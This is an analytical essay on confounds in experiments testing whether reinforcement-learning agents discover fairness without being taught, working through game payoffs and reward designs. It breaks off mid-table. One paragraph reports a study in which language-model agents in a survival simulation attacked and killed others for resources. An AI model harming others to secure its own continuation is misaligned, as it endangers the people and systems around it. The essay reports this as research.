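# Confounds in testing whether artificial agents discover fairness without being taught it

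## What would it mean for artificial agents to discover fairness untaught?

People in very different societies share food, take turns and resent cheats, and philosophers have long disagreed about why. Some think fairness is a habit of our species, produced by evolution and upbringing. Others think it is closer to the solution to a problem, which any capable creature living among others would eventually discover. Some researchers hope to test the second view on artificial agents, which are programs that learn by trial and error, share no evolutionary history with us and have not been taught fairness. They plan to put several agents in a simulated world with something to divide, let them learn, and see how they divide it.

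The plan depends heavily on giving the agents no instruction in fairness. But a designer can supply fairness without mentioning it, through the scoring, the rules of the world or the choice of what to count. If that happens, the fairness the agents appear to discover comes from the designer's own assumptions.

### How the agents learn

The usual method is reinforcement learning. An agent receives an observation, such as the position of nearby apples, and chooses an action. The environment then moves on a step and returns a number, the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and in most current work it is a neural network. Training adjusts the policy so that actions that led to high reward become more probable. More exactly, the agent learns to maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps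 and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A training run starts from an arbitrary policy and continues until the researcher stops it, often after millions of steps. Because chance affects the result, researchers normally repeat the run from several random starts.

Nothing in this procedure refers to anyone else's welfare. An agent that earns one point per apple learns whatever behaviour brings it apples. When several agents learn in the same world, each is part of the others' environment, so the behaviour that earns one agent reward depends on what the others have learned so far.

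### Two games

Two small games are enough to make much of the argument about untaught fairness. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 each | you 0, other 5 |
| You defect | you 5, other 0 | 1 each |

Suppose the other player cooperates with probability p. Cooperating then earns 3p on average, and defecting earns 5p + 1(1 − p), which is 1 + 4p. Defecting is ahead by 1 + p, and that is positive whatever p may be. Two agents with separate networks, each learning only from its own reward in single rounds, will therefore tend towards mutual defection and 1 point each, although 3 each was available. A situation of this shape, where each gains by defecting and all would do better if all cooperated, is a social dilemma. (If the same two players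 meet again and again and can remember, retaliation becomes possible and the sum changes.)

In the ultimatum game, two players divide a gain that already exists. The proposer suggests how to split a sum, say 10, and the responder accepts or rejects the split. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder that cares only about its own payoff should therefore accept an offer of 1, and a proposer that expects this should offer 1 and keep 9. But many human proposers offer close to half, and many human responders reject small offers at a cost to themselves, so researchers use the game to probe fairness.

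Cooperation should not be confused with fairness. In the prisoner's dilemma, the players receive equal payoffs if they both cooperate, but they also receive equal payoffs, of 1 each, if they both defect.

### What might count as fairness

For example, two agents might pool the apples they pick. If agent A brings 9 and agent B brings 3, they must divide 12 apples.

Splitting the pot V equally among n agents gives each agent V/n, which here is 6. Splitting it by contribution gives agent i the amount V × cᵢ/Σc, where cᵢ is what that agent contributed and Σc is the total contributed. Here, the two agents would get 9 and 3.

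Raising the worst off, an idea that the philosopher John Rawls made famous, means choosing the division whose smallest share is as large as possible. With a fixed pot of 12, this also gives 6 and 6. It can differ from equal shares when the division affects the size of the pot. Suppose A picks more when it can keep more, and the options are 6 each, or 11 for A and 7 for B. Concern for the worst off favours the unequal division because B gets 7 instead of 6, while a strict egalitarian would choose 6 each.

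Treating like cases alike constrains the rule for dividing the apples but doesn't fix the size of the shares. If the agents swap circumstances, their shares must swap too. Had B brought the 9 apples and A the 3, B should get what A got before. Equal shares and division by contribution both pass this test, but so does "whoever brings more takes everything". A rule like "A gets nine because it is A" fails. This is the least demanding of the four ideas, and what it rules out depends heavily on which differences between agents one counts as relevant.

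If two agents settle at 9 and 3, an experimenter can thus report either proportional fairness or a threefold inequality from the same data. This problem is hard to see in the ultimatum game because neither player has earned the 10 being divided, so contribution gives no guidance and an even split looks like the only candidate for fairness. Anyone who claims that agents "discovered fairness" needs to specify which of these ideas the agents discovered, preferably before the run.

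### What might count as untaught

In the weakest sense, "untaught" means only that the reward contains no fairness term. A proposer that keeps 7 receives a reward of 7, with nothing deducted for the gap between its share and the responder's. In a stricter sense, the agents also have no recorded human play to imitate, no human ratings of their conduct, and no training on text that people wrote. The strictest sense also requires that no design choice favour the fair outcome, including the payoffs, the available actions, who meets whom, and whether the agents share a network.

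Experiments often meet one grade and miss the next. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed agents driven by large language models in a simulated landscape where they used up energy and died when it reached zero. The agents could gather resources, share them, attack or reproduce. They shared when resources were abundant, and agents built on several of the models also killed others for resources. Nobody had explicitly programmed survival behaviour, so in that sense the sharing was spontaneous. But language models learn from human writing, which is full of people sharing food and fighting over it, and sharing was one of the actions the agents were given from the start. The study was designed to examine survival behaviour, not untaught fairness. As a test of untaught fairness, it would meet only the weakest grade.

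No experiment may ever fully meet the strictest grade, because someone has to design the agents' world. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) distinguishes norms that designers impose on agents from emergent norms, which form through repeated interaction without central design. Yet even for emergent norms, it lists task structure, frequency of interaction and the network of who interacts with whom among the factors that affect how fast norms form, what direction they take and how stable they are. A norm can be emergent in this sense and still owe its content to the person who designed the environment.

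### The argument from convergence

Curiosity about learning algorithms could be one reason to run such experiments, but the larger motive comes from metaethics, the branch of philosophy that asks, among other things, whether moral claims can be true independently of what anyone thinks. Moral realists hold that they can.

Proponents of this argument accept that humans agree on many moral matters, but note that this is easily explained by their shared biology, shared evolutionary past and largely shared culture. It would be harder to explain in the same way if very different minds reached the same moral intuitions, such as a human, an octopus (whose nervous system is barely centralised) with its intelligence somehow raised to the human level, and a machine built on other principles. The argument holds that such agreement would be more likely if there were moral facts for all of them to find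 than if there were none. Anyone who accepts this should respond to such agreement by becoming somewhat more confident in whatever the minds agreed on, and in the existence of moral facts. Proponents do not call this proof. They add that agreement on a negative would also count, for instance if very different minds all rejected the same moral theory.

People who doubt that moral facts exist could still expect artificial agents to discover fairness. A society whose members ultimately cared only about making paperclips and one whose members cared only about making staples would both quite likely ban theft, because widespread theft would reduce production. On this view, part of morality follows from the problem of living together, whatever the members of a society value, and the rest depends on what they happen to value. If fairness belongs to the first part, capable learners should keep finding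 it.

The standard objection is that agreement may reflect a shared bias. If humans and AI systems agree, the systems may have absorbed human data. If humans and octopuses agree, evolution may have pushed both the same way. A common source makes agreement likely whether or not there are moral facts, so the two probabilities in the inequality move together and agreement is no longer good evidence for such facts. Sceptics also cite the ban on theft, which minds may agree on only because cooperation helps with almost any goal. Unlike the others, this explanation doesn't involve one mind contaminating another. The experiment would still be evidence that fairness is widely useful, but realists would need further argument to show that there are moral facts.

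The objection is stronger for artificial agents because their designers could give them any ethical view. Some critics doubt that anyone could set up the experiment without building in the answer. Defenders reply that designers who can force a result don't have to. Designers can try to keep human influence out, for example by letting simulated evolution run for a very long time, and the evidence is weaker to the extent that they fail. That seems right, but it makes the philosophical argument only as good as the designer's account of what went into the agents and their world.

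The experiments also differ from the argument, which concerns minds with moral views. A trained agent that offers 5 out of 10 does so because that offer earned a high reward in training, and it need not have any view about what anyone ought to do. Researchers could read an artificial philosopher's reasoning and judge it on its merits, whether or not other minds agreed, but a small network that divides apples gives no reasons, so they have only its behaviour as evidence.

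### Emergent Machine Ethics

Emergent Machine Ethics (EME) is an organised research programme on ethics that arises among machines. It took shape in Japan, and Yamakawa, Ichise and colleagues (2025) presented it in *Toward Emergent Machine Ethics*, a technical report of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence. Machine ethics has been a field of computer science for about twenty years, and much of the work has taken a top-down approach, in which researchers specify ethical requirements, build them into a system and verify that the system meets them. EME is motivated by doubt that people can specify every requirement in advance for AI systems that are growing more capable and interacting more with one another. According to the organisers' *Report on the First International Workshop on Emergent Machine Ethics*, the programme complements formal methods by studying ethics that emerge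 from interactions among diverse intelligences.

The programme has three parts. Ethics Emergence Dynamics studies how ethics form and under what conditions they converge or diverge, and the organisers' report describes it as descriptive and value-neutral. It is the closest of the three to a test of untaught fairness, and it would use game theory and multi-agent reinforcement learning. The Inter-Intelligence Evaluation System would let humans and AI systems assess one another's conduct. In Human Co-creation Groundwork, humans first instil values, through methods that include imitation of human behaviour, and machine ethics can then develop from those values.

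EME's founders want advanced AI to end up with ethics that allow it to live alongside people, and they see well-chosen constraints, such as limits on computing power or communication, as a way to steer agents towards cooperation. This is sensible engineering, but it can't easily double as a test of discovery. It would fail two of the grades above because the agents start with human values and live in a world designed to favour cooperation.

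In January 2026 the programme shared a one-day workshop in Singapore with the formal-methods tradition, at the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). The call for papers, *AAAI Machine Ethics Workshop First CFP* (Slavkovik, 2025), invited work on cooperation that emerges without external enforcement and on benchmarks for emergent ethics. *Preface for The Machine Ethics Workshop* (Yamakawa, Slavkovik and colleagues) reports that the organisers received 23 submissions and accepted 11. Among the contributions, Inoue (2026) considered which parts of democratic processes language models should not automate, and *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) addressed how to govern preferences that change as people and AI systems interact. Tennant (2026), one of the two invited speakers, argued in *Between Rules and Reasoning* for a hybrid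 in which researchers state moral goals formally and use reinforcement learning to make language-model agents internalise them. Because people supply the moral goals in that design, the experiment can show only how well the agents adopt them.

The programme has so far offered more plans than experiments on fairness. Its founders have described EME as a theoretical framework, with large simulations still to come. The workshop preface lists emergent ethics in multi-agent systems among the day's themes, so individual papers may well contain simulations, but it reports no experiment in which untaught agents arrived at fairness. Evidence has to come from older, more ordinary research on learning agents in social dilemmas, most of which had other aims.

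### How a designer can supply the result

A confound, in this setting, is a feature of the design that would produce the fair result whether or not the agents discover fairness. Suppose a researcher puts two agents in separate fenced gardens, each with ten apples, and gives them one point per apple they collect. After training, both agents earn ten points. The fence and the equal number of apples produce this equality, and would do so even if neither agent could detect the other.

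Real cases are less obvious, and there are five main routes. The ultimatum game with a sum of 10 can illustrate most of them.

The most direct way to teach an agent fairness is through its reward. If the designer deducts enough points from a proposer for earning more than its partner, an even split becomes the highest-scoring move, and the agent finds it as it would any other.

Payoffs can also produce equal offers without any fairness term. If the designer scripts the responder to refuse every offer below 5 out of 10, the proposer earns 5 by offering 5 and nothing by offering less, so an entirely selfish learner ends up proposing equal shares.

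A shared network is harder to spot. Researchers often train several agents as copies of one network with the same weights, because this takes less computation. Suppose the network learns to offer 1 and keep 9, and two copies take turns as proposer. Each copy earns 9 in half the rounds and 1 in the other half, an average of 5. Their total earnings are equal even though every division was 9 to 1.

Human ideas of fairness can reach agents through their training text or through the design of the simulated world. A language model's training text may include many accounts of the ultimatum game, including descriptions of what decent people offer. A simulated village with property, markets and courts brings human arrangements into the experiment even if its agents were never trained on human text.

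The last route is measurement. In the shared-network case, a researcher who compares total earnings will find equality, while one who looks at single rounds will find gross inequality. If the score is based only on the gap between payoffs, two agents locked in mutual defection would get a perfect score. The choice of score can also bring in the values of the people who chose it. Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, want researchers to make explicit the value and cultural assumptions behind benchmarks for ethical reinforcement learning, and a fairness score is such a benchmark.

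## What follows when concern for others is written into the reward?

The best-known experiment that puts fairness into the reward comes from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In *Inequity aversion resolves intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) took a formula that economists use to describe people's dislike of unequal outcomes and added it to the rewards of learning agents. Groups of these agents then cooperated in games where ordinary agents did badly. To use such results as evidence that agents discover fairness, we need to know how much of the cooperation came from the formula, and simple arithmetic gives much of the answer.

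### Envy and guilt as subtractions

The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed the formula in 1999. In a group of N players, where player i receives the payoff rᵢ, the value of the outcome to player i is

Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N−1) × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N−1) × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

Both sums run over the other players j. The first adds up how far the others are ahead of i, and the second how far they are behind. The weight α scales the penalty for earning less than others, and β scales the penalty for earning more. Hughes and colleagues treat the two penalties as crude models of envy and guilt. These names are convenient, but the penalties only subtract from the agent's reward.

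The formula can account for how people behave in the ultimatum game. Suppose a proposer offers x out of 10, with x below 5. The responder gets x − α(10 − 2x) if it accepts and 0 if it refuses, since refusal leaves no gap to penalise. It therefore does better to refuse any offer below 2.5 when α is 0.5, and any offer below about 4.55 when α is 5. Each extra point the proposer gives away lowers its own share by 1 and narrows the gap by 2, which reduces its penalty by 2β. If β exceeds 0.5, its best move is therefore an even split, even against a responder that would accept anything. If a researcher trained agents with these weights and they split the sum evenly, the experiment would mainly confirm that the learning algorithm works.

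In the prisoner's dilemma, a large enough guilt weight β creates a coordination game, in which each player does best by matching the other. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player that exploits a cooperator gets 5 − 5β. Mutual cooperation still pays 3 because it leaves no gap between the players, so cooperation is the best reply to cooperation when β is above 0.4. Mutual defection also leaves no gap and still pays 1, while cooperating with a defector pays 0 − 5α, where α is the envy weight. Defection therefore remains the best reply to defection however large β is.

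The outcome the learners reach then depends on the weights and on where they start. With β at 0.5 and no envy, if the other player cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns 3p and defecting earns 2.5p + (1 − p), so cooperating earns more only when p is above two thirds. Agents that begin by choosing at random, with p around one half, would still tend to end up in mutual defection. With β above 0.6, the same start favours cooperation. Envy works against cooperation here because it makes being exploited worse. With β still at 0.5, an α of 5 raises the threshold from two thirds to 98 per cent.

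A fairness term doesn't guarantee a good result, and a researcher could truthfully say that the agents had to learn to reach it. But in single rounds, the cooperative outcome is stable only because of β, which the designer chose.

### Five agents, a river and an orchard

Longer games create a difficulty for the formula. If agent A eats an apple at step 10 and agent B eats one at step 12, a step-by-step comparison puts A ahead and then B, although they have earned the same. Hughes and colleagues therefore compared running totals in which old rewards fade. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, write agent i's total at step t as

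eᵢ(t) = γλ × eᵢ(t − 1) + rᵢ(t)

where γ and λ are numbers between 0 and 1 that together set how fast old rewards fade. At each step the agent receives its ordinary reward minus envy and guilt, which the designers now compute from these totals.

Hughes and colleagues also let every agent see every player's running total at every step, information that few foragers have. The reward gave the agents a reason to compare earnings, and the totals made the comparison possible. Researchers testing for untaught fairness would have to account for both.

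The two main games put five agents on a grid and give a reward of 1 for each apple an agent collects. In Cleanup, apples grow in a field only if a separate body of water is clean enough. Waste builds up in the water, and agents get no reward for removing it. An agent that stays in the field can still pick the apples that grow because others cleaned. In Harvest, apples regrow faster when more apples remain nearby, and never regrow in a patch stripped bare. Everyone does better if all hold back, but each agent gains by picking quickly. In both games, agents can also fine one another with a beam.

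The baseline agents used A3C, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, without the two penalties, and they failed to reach a good collective outcome in either game. Guilt greatly improved the outcome in Cleanup, but envy did not. In groups of five guilty agents, two regularly cleaned large amounts of waste, and the group's total return was high. Hughes and colleagues explain that cleaning was the fastest way for an agent to reduce its guilt, because it produced apples for the others.

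In Harvest, guilt in all five agents helped only a little, while envy helped a great deal, even when only one of the five was envious. The envious agent fined those that picked too much. This was wasteful because the group lost huge amounts of reward to fines.

Hughes and colleagues tried a range of values for the weights and got their best results with α at 5 and β at 0.05. This is ordinary tuning for their purposes, but in a test of whether agents discover fairness it would be a second way of building in the result, because the researchers would have selected the strength of preference that produces cooperation.

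Three smaller games show the effect of the reward most plainly. Two agents occupy separate rooms, and one of them has a button. In the first game, all the apples start in the left room, and the left agent can press the button to send any it hasn't yet eaten to the right. It can only lose apples by pressing. Baseline agents didn't press the button, as expected of selfish players, while guilty agents pressed it significantly more often. In another game, the right agent starts with half as many apples as the left and can destroy the left agent's remaining supply, which envious agents did even though they gained no apples by it.

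Hughes and colleagues presented these games as a match for the dictator game, in which one person decides how much of a sum to give a stranger and most people give between 10 and 50 per cent. The match is good evidence that the penalties do in a simulated world what Fehr and Schmidt designed them to do in theory, but not that a learner without the penalties would share.

### What one extra apple costs

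A guilt weight of 0.05 would have little effect in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, where exploiting a cooperator would still earn 4.75, compared with 3 for cooperating. In the longer games, though, the same apple lowers an agent's reward repeatedly, because its fading value stays in the agent's running total. If the others earn nothing, one apple reduces the agent's reward by 0.05 at the step when the agent eats it, by 0.05 × γλ at the next step, by 0.05 × (γλ)² at the one after, and so on, for a total of 0.05/(1 − γλ).

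The guilt from one apple depends heavily on how fast the totals fade. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020), which also used Cleanup, set γ to 0.99. With that value and a λ of 0.95, the guilt comes to 0.05/0.0595, or about 0.84. *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up from DeepMind, used a single decay of 0.975 in place of the product γλ. At that rate, the same guilt weight would produce a penalty of 2 per apple, twice what the apple is worth.

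Both figures are slightly too high, because the agent discounts penalties that arrive later. With γ at 0.99 they fall to about 0.73 and 1.44. Under the faster fading, then, an agent that eats while the others go without keeps roughly a quarter of the apple's value. Under the slower fading it would do better not to eat at all. (The guilt halves if the agent is ahead of only two of the other four, and disappears if everyone has earned the same.)

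Envy at a weight of 5 is far stronger. When one neighbour eats an apple and the envious agent has none, the envious agent loses 5/4 of reward immediately and, with the faster fading, about 21 in total before discounting. If it fires the beam, it loses only 1 and the target loses 50. It is therefore much less surprising that one envious agent could police a whole group.

### Other rewards that refer to other agents

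Researchers have tried many other rewards, some of which specify the desired conduct much more directly than the Fehr–Schmidt penalties do. The most explicit are in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023), which bases rewards on moral theories. Its moral agents learn from these rewards instead of the game's own payoff.

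Tennant and colleagues reward their utilitarian agent with the sum of both players' payoffs. The "virtue-equality" agent receives 1 − |r₁ − r₂|/(r₁ + r₂), which is 1 when the payoffs are equal and 0 when one player gets everything. A deontological agent, meaning one that follows a duty whatever the consequences, loses 5 if it defects against a partner that cooperated in the previous round. The "virtue-kindness" agent receives 5 whenever it cooperates, so it can earn its reward without noticing how its partner is doing. The researchers also use the virtue-equality agent's reward formula to measure how equal the results are, so a high score for that agent shows only that it learned to increase its reward, not that it discovered fairness.

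A softer approach, which Demir and colleagues trace to Peysakhovich and Lerer, uses a parameter to set how prosocial an agent is. In a simple version, the agent receives (1 − w) times its own payoff plus w times its partner's. In the 5, 3, 1, 0 dilemma, any w above 0.4 makes cooperation the better choice whatever the other player does, so the dilemma disappears, which the Fehr–Schmidt penalties could not achieve. But writing concern for others into the reward does not necessarily write in fairness, because this reward contains no preference for equality. An agent dividing a fixed sum of 10 would keep all of it if w were below 0.5 and give all of it away if w were above 0.5.

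Social value orientation, which McKee and colleagues brought to learning agents, expresses how an agent's reward compares with the others' as an angle. Demir and colleagues calculate it as the arctangent of the others' average total reward so far divided by the agent's own. The angle is 45 degrees for an agent that earns as much as the others and 0 for one that earns everything. The designer picks a target angle and deducts reward in proportion to the agent's distance from it. With a target of 45 degrees, two agents that end up with 9 apples and 3 are each about 27 degrees off and lose the same amount. The penalty applies even if each agent picked the apples it ended up with, which would make the division fair by contribution.

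A designer who prefers Rawls's principle could use a maximin rule, which sets each agent's reward to the smaller of the two payoffs. The table shows what one player receives in each outcome of the same dilemma under several of these rewards.

| Reward | Both cooperate | It defects alone | It cooperates alone | Both defect | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff only | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 | Defect |
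| Guilt of 0.5, no envy | 3 | 2.5 | 0 | 1 | Match the other player |
| Equality only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Match the other player |
| Smaller payoff | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Match the other player |
| Half own, half partner's | 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 | Cooperate |
| 5 for cooperating | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | Cooperate |

In every row except the first, the designer's formula removes any reason for the two agents to stop cooperating.

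Social influence, a reward from Jaques and colleagues, is much less direct. Demir and colleagues describe it as an intrinsic drive that uses models of other agents to calculate an agent's social impact. An agent can have an impact by helping or by getting in the way, so the reward doesn't favor improving anyone's welfare. It does reward agents for taking account of one another, which may be a large part of what fairness requires. Fairness that appeared under this reward would be stronger evidence of discovery than fairness under any of the rewards in the table, but weaker than fairness among agents rewarded only for their own apples.

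### Choosing the kind of fairness

A designer who puts fairness into the reward also has to choose a kind of fairness, and Demir and colleagues show that a plausible choice can turn out badly. They ran Harvest with ten agents, half of which earned 0.5 per apple and half 1.5. Under the Fehr–Schmidt penalties, the low earners fell behind through no agent's fault, and the envy penalty was so heavy that they stopped moving. The high earners collected the remaining apples. Under social value orientation, the low earners targeted the high earners with their beams. A hit removed the target from the game for a while, which narrowed the gap in earnings and so raised the attacker's reward.

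As a remedy, Demir and colleagues propose judging each agent against its own range. They replace the running total e with (e − lowest)/(highest − lowest), using the lowest and highest totals that the agent has had so far. In their example, one of two prisoners has a previous conviction that adds five years to every sentence. If both cooperate, they serve one year and six years. The second prisoner serves much longer, but each is two thirds of the way up their own scale, so their rescaled totals are equal and the comparison shows no unfairness. Demir and colleagues also give a heavier fairness weight to agents with more influence over the world, which they compare to progressive taxation.

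With these changes and another that let agents share information locally, both groups in Harvest cooperated more and the targeted attacks stopped. This seems a clear engineering improvement, but it rests on the ethical judgement that an agent earning three times as much per apple isn't unfairly ahead if everyone is doing well by their own standards. Many egalitarians would reject that judgement. It would also be wrong to claim that these agents discovered a relative conception of fairness, because the rescaling formula built it into their rewards.

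### Letting evolution write the reward

Hughes and colleagues left open whether inequity aversion could evolve in learning agents without being written in. Wang and colleagues studied this question in Cleanup and Harvest by giving each agent two neural networks. A policy network chose actions and learned in the usual way. A reward network with only two hidden units took in information about all five players' earnings and put out an extra reward. In the main version, this information was a running total for each player in which older earnings counted for less. The reward networks changed more slowly, through mutation and selection. In principle, they could come to express envy, guilt, generosity or little of any of these.

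The result depended on how selection worked. In one arrangement, each agent had its own reward network, and selection favoured agents that earned the most for themselves. When these agents were matched with random partners, they did no better in Cleanup than agents with no reward network, and only moderately better in Harvest. In another arrangement, all five players in a game shared one reward network, and selection favoured the networks whose groups earned the most in total. These groups did as well as groups with the hand-written penalties from 2018.

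The prisoner's dilemma shows why it matters whether players share a reward network. Suppose one network makes agents cooperate and another makes them defect. If each agent carries its own network and meets partners at random, a defector that meets a cooperator earns 5 while the cooperator earns 0, so defection spreads. If both players always use the same network, defectors never meet cooperators. Two cooperators then earn 6 in total and two defectors earn 2, so selection on the total spreads cooperation.

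Wang and colleagues found that matching cooperators with cooperators also worked, as long as the agents had reward networks. The researchers did the matching themselves, and in Cleanup they ranked agents by how many steps each had spent cleaning. With either method, something outside the agents protected cooperators from exploitation.

Selection between groups thus makes collective welfare the criterion of success, one level above the reward. The experimenters did not write a fairness term, but they did decide that reward networks would survive according to their group's total and that partners would share the same network. The inputs narrowed the search further, because a reward network received only information about players' earnings, so any preference it evolved had to be about earnings.

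The experiment by Wang and colleagues seems a reasonable model of how concern for others might arise in a species. Human groups may have competed in a similar way, and they suggest that a shared reward network could represent a cultural norm, which spreads with the success of the groups that hold it. The convergence argument still has to meet the stricter standard, because it needs capable learners to reach fairness from many starting points. When Wang and colleagues let selection act on individuals who met at random, concern for others mostly failed to evolve.

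It is also doubtful that the networks evolved fairness. Wang and colleagues interpret the final weights as showing that the networks that did well in Cleanup simply treated other agents' rewards as rewarding, which is closer to prosocial mixing than to inequity aversion. The networks that did well in Harvest were more complex. Equality was very high in Harvest with the main version of the shared network, but in Cleanup it was lower and less steady even when groups earned a lot. Selection on group totals would be expected to produce this result, since a group in which two agents clean and three eat can do very well without being equal. Two games are too few to settle the matter, but in Cleanup concern for the group did not come with concern for equal shares.

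### What the researchers were trying to do

Most of the researchers would probably agree with much of this, because they were not testing whether agents discover fairness untaught. Hughes and colleagues wanted to help explain how large-scale cooperation among people emerges and persists. They started from evidence that many people dislike inequity and asked what such a preference does once agents have it.

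In a published review of the paper for NIPS 2018, the machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS, one reviewer asked what the research programme was for. The reviewer asked why a team that controls all the agents, as in robot football, wouldn't optimise their joint reward, and whether guilt would make an agent easy to exploit when other people control some of the agents. If the aim was to study how such tendencies evolve, the reviewer wanted to see how each type of agent fares in mixed populations. The reviewer did not suggest testing whether agents discover fairness by themselves.

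The other teams are also open about their aims. Tennant and colleagues call their moral rewards predefined and study what happens when agents with different moralities meet. Demir and colleagues want methods that make unequal agents cooperate. Wang and colleagues come closest to claiming discovery, because they present evolution as a way to avoid writing the motivation by hand and as a possible explanation of where social preferences come from. Even they say that naive natural selection did not produce cooperation and that they had to structure the selection. The confound arises mainly when someone else cites the cooperation without mentioning the reward.

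However, a fairness term in the reward does not necessarily explain all the fairness that agents show. Zhang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework*, had two agents play the ultimatum game repeatedly in fixed roles. The proposer could offer 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8 of the sum, and the responder could set its minimum at the same three levels. Each agent kept separate estimates of how much payoff and how much fairness an action would bring, and received a fairness bonus whenever the two payoffs were equal. A weight ω, between 0 and 1, set how much the fairness estimate counted.

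Raising ω pushed the share of even offers close to 100 per cent, as expected. At moderate values of ω, however, many responders switched to the lowest minimum, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as forgiveness towards an occasional low offer. When only fairness counted, responders used all three minimums about equally often. A refused offer leaves both players with nothing, which is an equal division, so the minimum made no difference to their reward.

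When ω = 0, the agents care only about payoff. Zhang and colleagues report from earlier work that proposers still offer half about 85 per cent of the time in this case, and responders demand half about as often. The fairness bonus therefore accounts for at most the remaining 15 percentage points of even offers. The first explanations to check for the other 85 are the payoffs and the short menu of offers.

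## How far do the payoffs and options decide the result?

The payoff-only agents in the ultimatum game made even offers about 85 per cent of the time. They had no fairness term that could explain this, so it looks like much better evidence of discovery than results where the designer wrote the reward. But the designer also chose how often the players meet, what each outcome pays, which offers exist and what the players can see, any of which could favour an even split.

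### What repetition makes possible

In the prisoner's dilemma, the threat of retaliation can make cooperation worthwhile for selfish players who expect to meet again. According to the folk theorem, the main result about such repeated games, if players are patient enough, repetition can sustain almost any average payoffs that the game allows and that give each player more than it could secure alone. Payoffs are sustained when neither player would gain by departing from the arrangement that produces them.

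Take the game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and suppose both players use permanent retaliation: they cooperate until the other defects, and then defect for ever. With a discount factor of γ, a player that keeps cooperating earns 3 + 3γ + 3γ² + …, which is 3/(1 − γ). A player that defects earns 5 once and 1 in every later round, which is 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperating is at least as good when

γ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

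The designer sets every number in this condition. If mutual defection pays 2 instead of 1, the threshold rises to (5 − 3)/(5 − 2), or two thirds. The same two players, with a discount factor of 0.6, could therefore sustain cooperation in the original game but not in the altered one.

Repetition can sustain unequal arrangements too. Suppose A and B both cooperate in odd rounds, while in even rounds A defects and B cooperates. A earns 4 per round on average and B earns 1.5. If any departure from this pattern leads to permanent mutual defection, B would then earn only 1 per round, so a patient B does better to accept the arrangement. Neither player gains by departing from it once the discount factor γ reaches about 0.84. At γ = 0.9, both equal cooperation and this unequal arrangement can be sustained, and the theorem gives no reason to expect one over the other.

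Which arrangement learners reach depends on how they learn. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 1, mutual defection pays 0, and a lone defector gets 1.2 while its partner loses 0.2. The temptation to defect is small, and permanent retaliation would sustain cooperation at any discount factor γ above one sixth. But two learning agents cooperated at a high level only when they learned slowly from each new round and gave heavy weight to the future. At other settings they cooperated a little or not at all. Their payoffs were nearly equal almost everywhere, including where both always defected, but became very unequal near the edges of the range that produced high cooperation. A researcher who tested only one setting could therefore report cooperation,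 equality without cooperation, or marked inequality, depending on the setting.

### Two learners and three offers

The 85 per cent figure comes from *Decoding fairness* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). In most earlier models of fairness, players copied better-off neighbours, and researchers explained fair offers by adding factors such as reputation or a spatial layout. Zheng and colleagues had players learn by trial and error instead, and concluded that "exogenous factors are not needed".

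Their two agents use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning in which an agent keeps a table of numbers. Each number estimates how much the agent will earn, now and later, by taking a given action in a given situation. After each round, the agent updates the number it has just used:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (payoff + γ × best estimate for the next situation)

Here α is the learning rate, between 0 and 1, not the envy weight that shares its symbol. An agent with a small α updates its estimates slowly and so retains more of its past experience. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate in 99 rounds out of 100 and otherwise picks at random.

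The proposer can offer a low share l, exactly 0.5, or a high share h, where l is 0.3 and h is 0.8 in the main runs. Without seeing the offer, the responder chooses the smallest share it will accept from the same three values, and the deal goes through if the offer is at least that large. Both agents see both choices from the previous round, which gives nine possible situations. The agents take turns as proposer. Zheng and colleagues found much the same results with random or fixed roles, and with 50 players arranged in a line. They continued each run for 100 million rounds before measuring.

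Fair play dominated when the learning rate α was small and the discount factor γ was large. With both at 0.1, the agents settled on low offers and low minimums, because a responder that barely values the future gains nothing by refusing. With both at 0.9, the agents overwrote what they had learned so quickly that no stable pattern formed.

Where fairness did emerge, it emerged in two phases. In the first, choices that often led to failed deals disappeared. Responders stopped demanding 0.8 because most offers fell short of it, and proposers then had no reason to offer that much. The combination of a low offer and a minimum of 0.5 also disappeared, because it earned neither player anything. After about 60,000 rounds, almost every deal went through, and three combinations remained: a low offer with a low minimum, an even offer with a low minimum, and an even offer with a minimum of 0.5.

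In the second phase, the even offer with a low minimum was unstable. The responder was already getting 0.5 and had no reason to raise its minimum, so the proposer learned that it could offer 0.3 instead. Once offers were low, the responder sometimes tried a minimum of 0.5. Either the proposer raised its offer to 0.5 and both agents settled on the even split, or the proposer kept offering 0.3 and the responder went back to accepting it. Both outcomes tended to last once the agents' preferences had become strong. The percentages therefore seem to reflect how many runs ended in each outcome more than how often a typical pair switched between them.

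The even split also became less common as the low offer, l, increased. As a rough explanation, suppose a single refusal were enough to secure the even split in every later round. A responder that always accepts the low offer earns l/(1 − γ) in total, while one that refuses once earns nothing in that round and 0.5 in each later round, for a total of 0.5γ/(1 − γ). Refusing earns at least as much as accepting if γ is at least 2l, so a higher low offer requires a higher γ.

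| Low offer | Smallest γ at which one refusal pays | Fair choices in the simulations, with γ at 0.9 |
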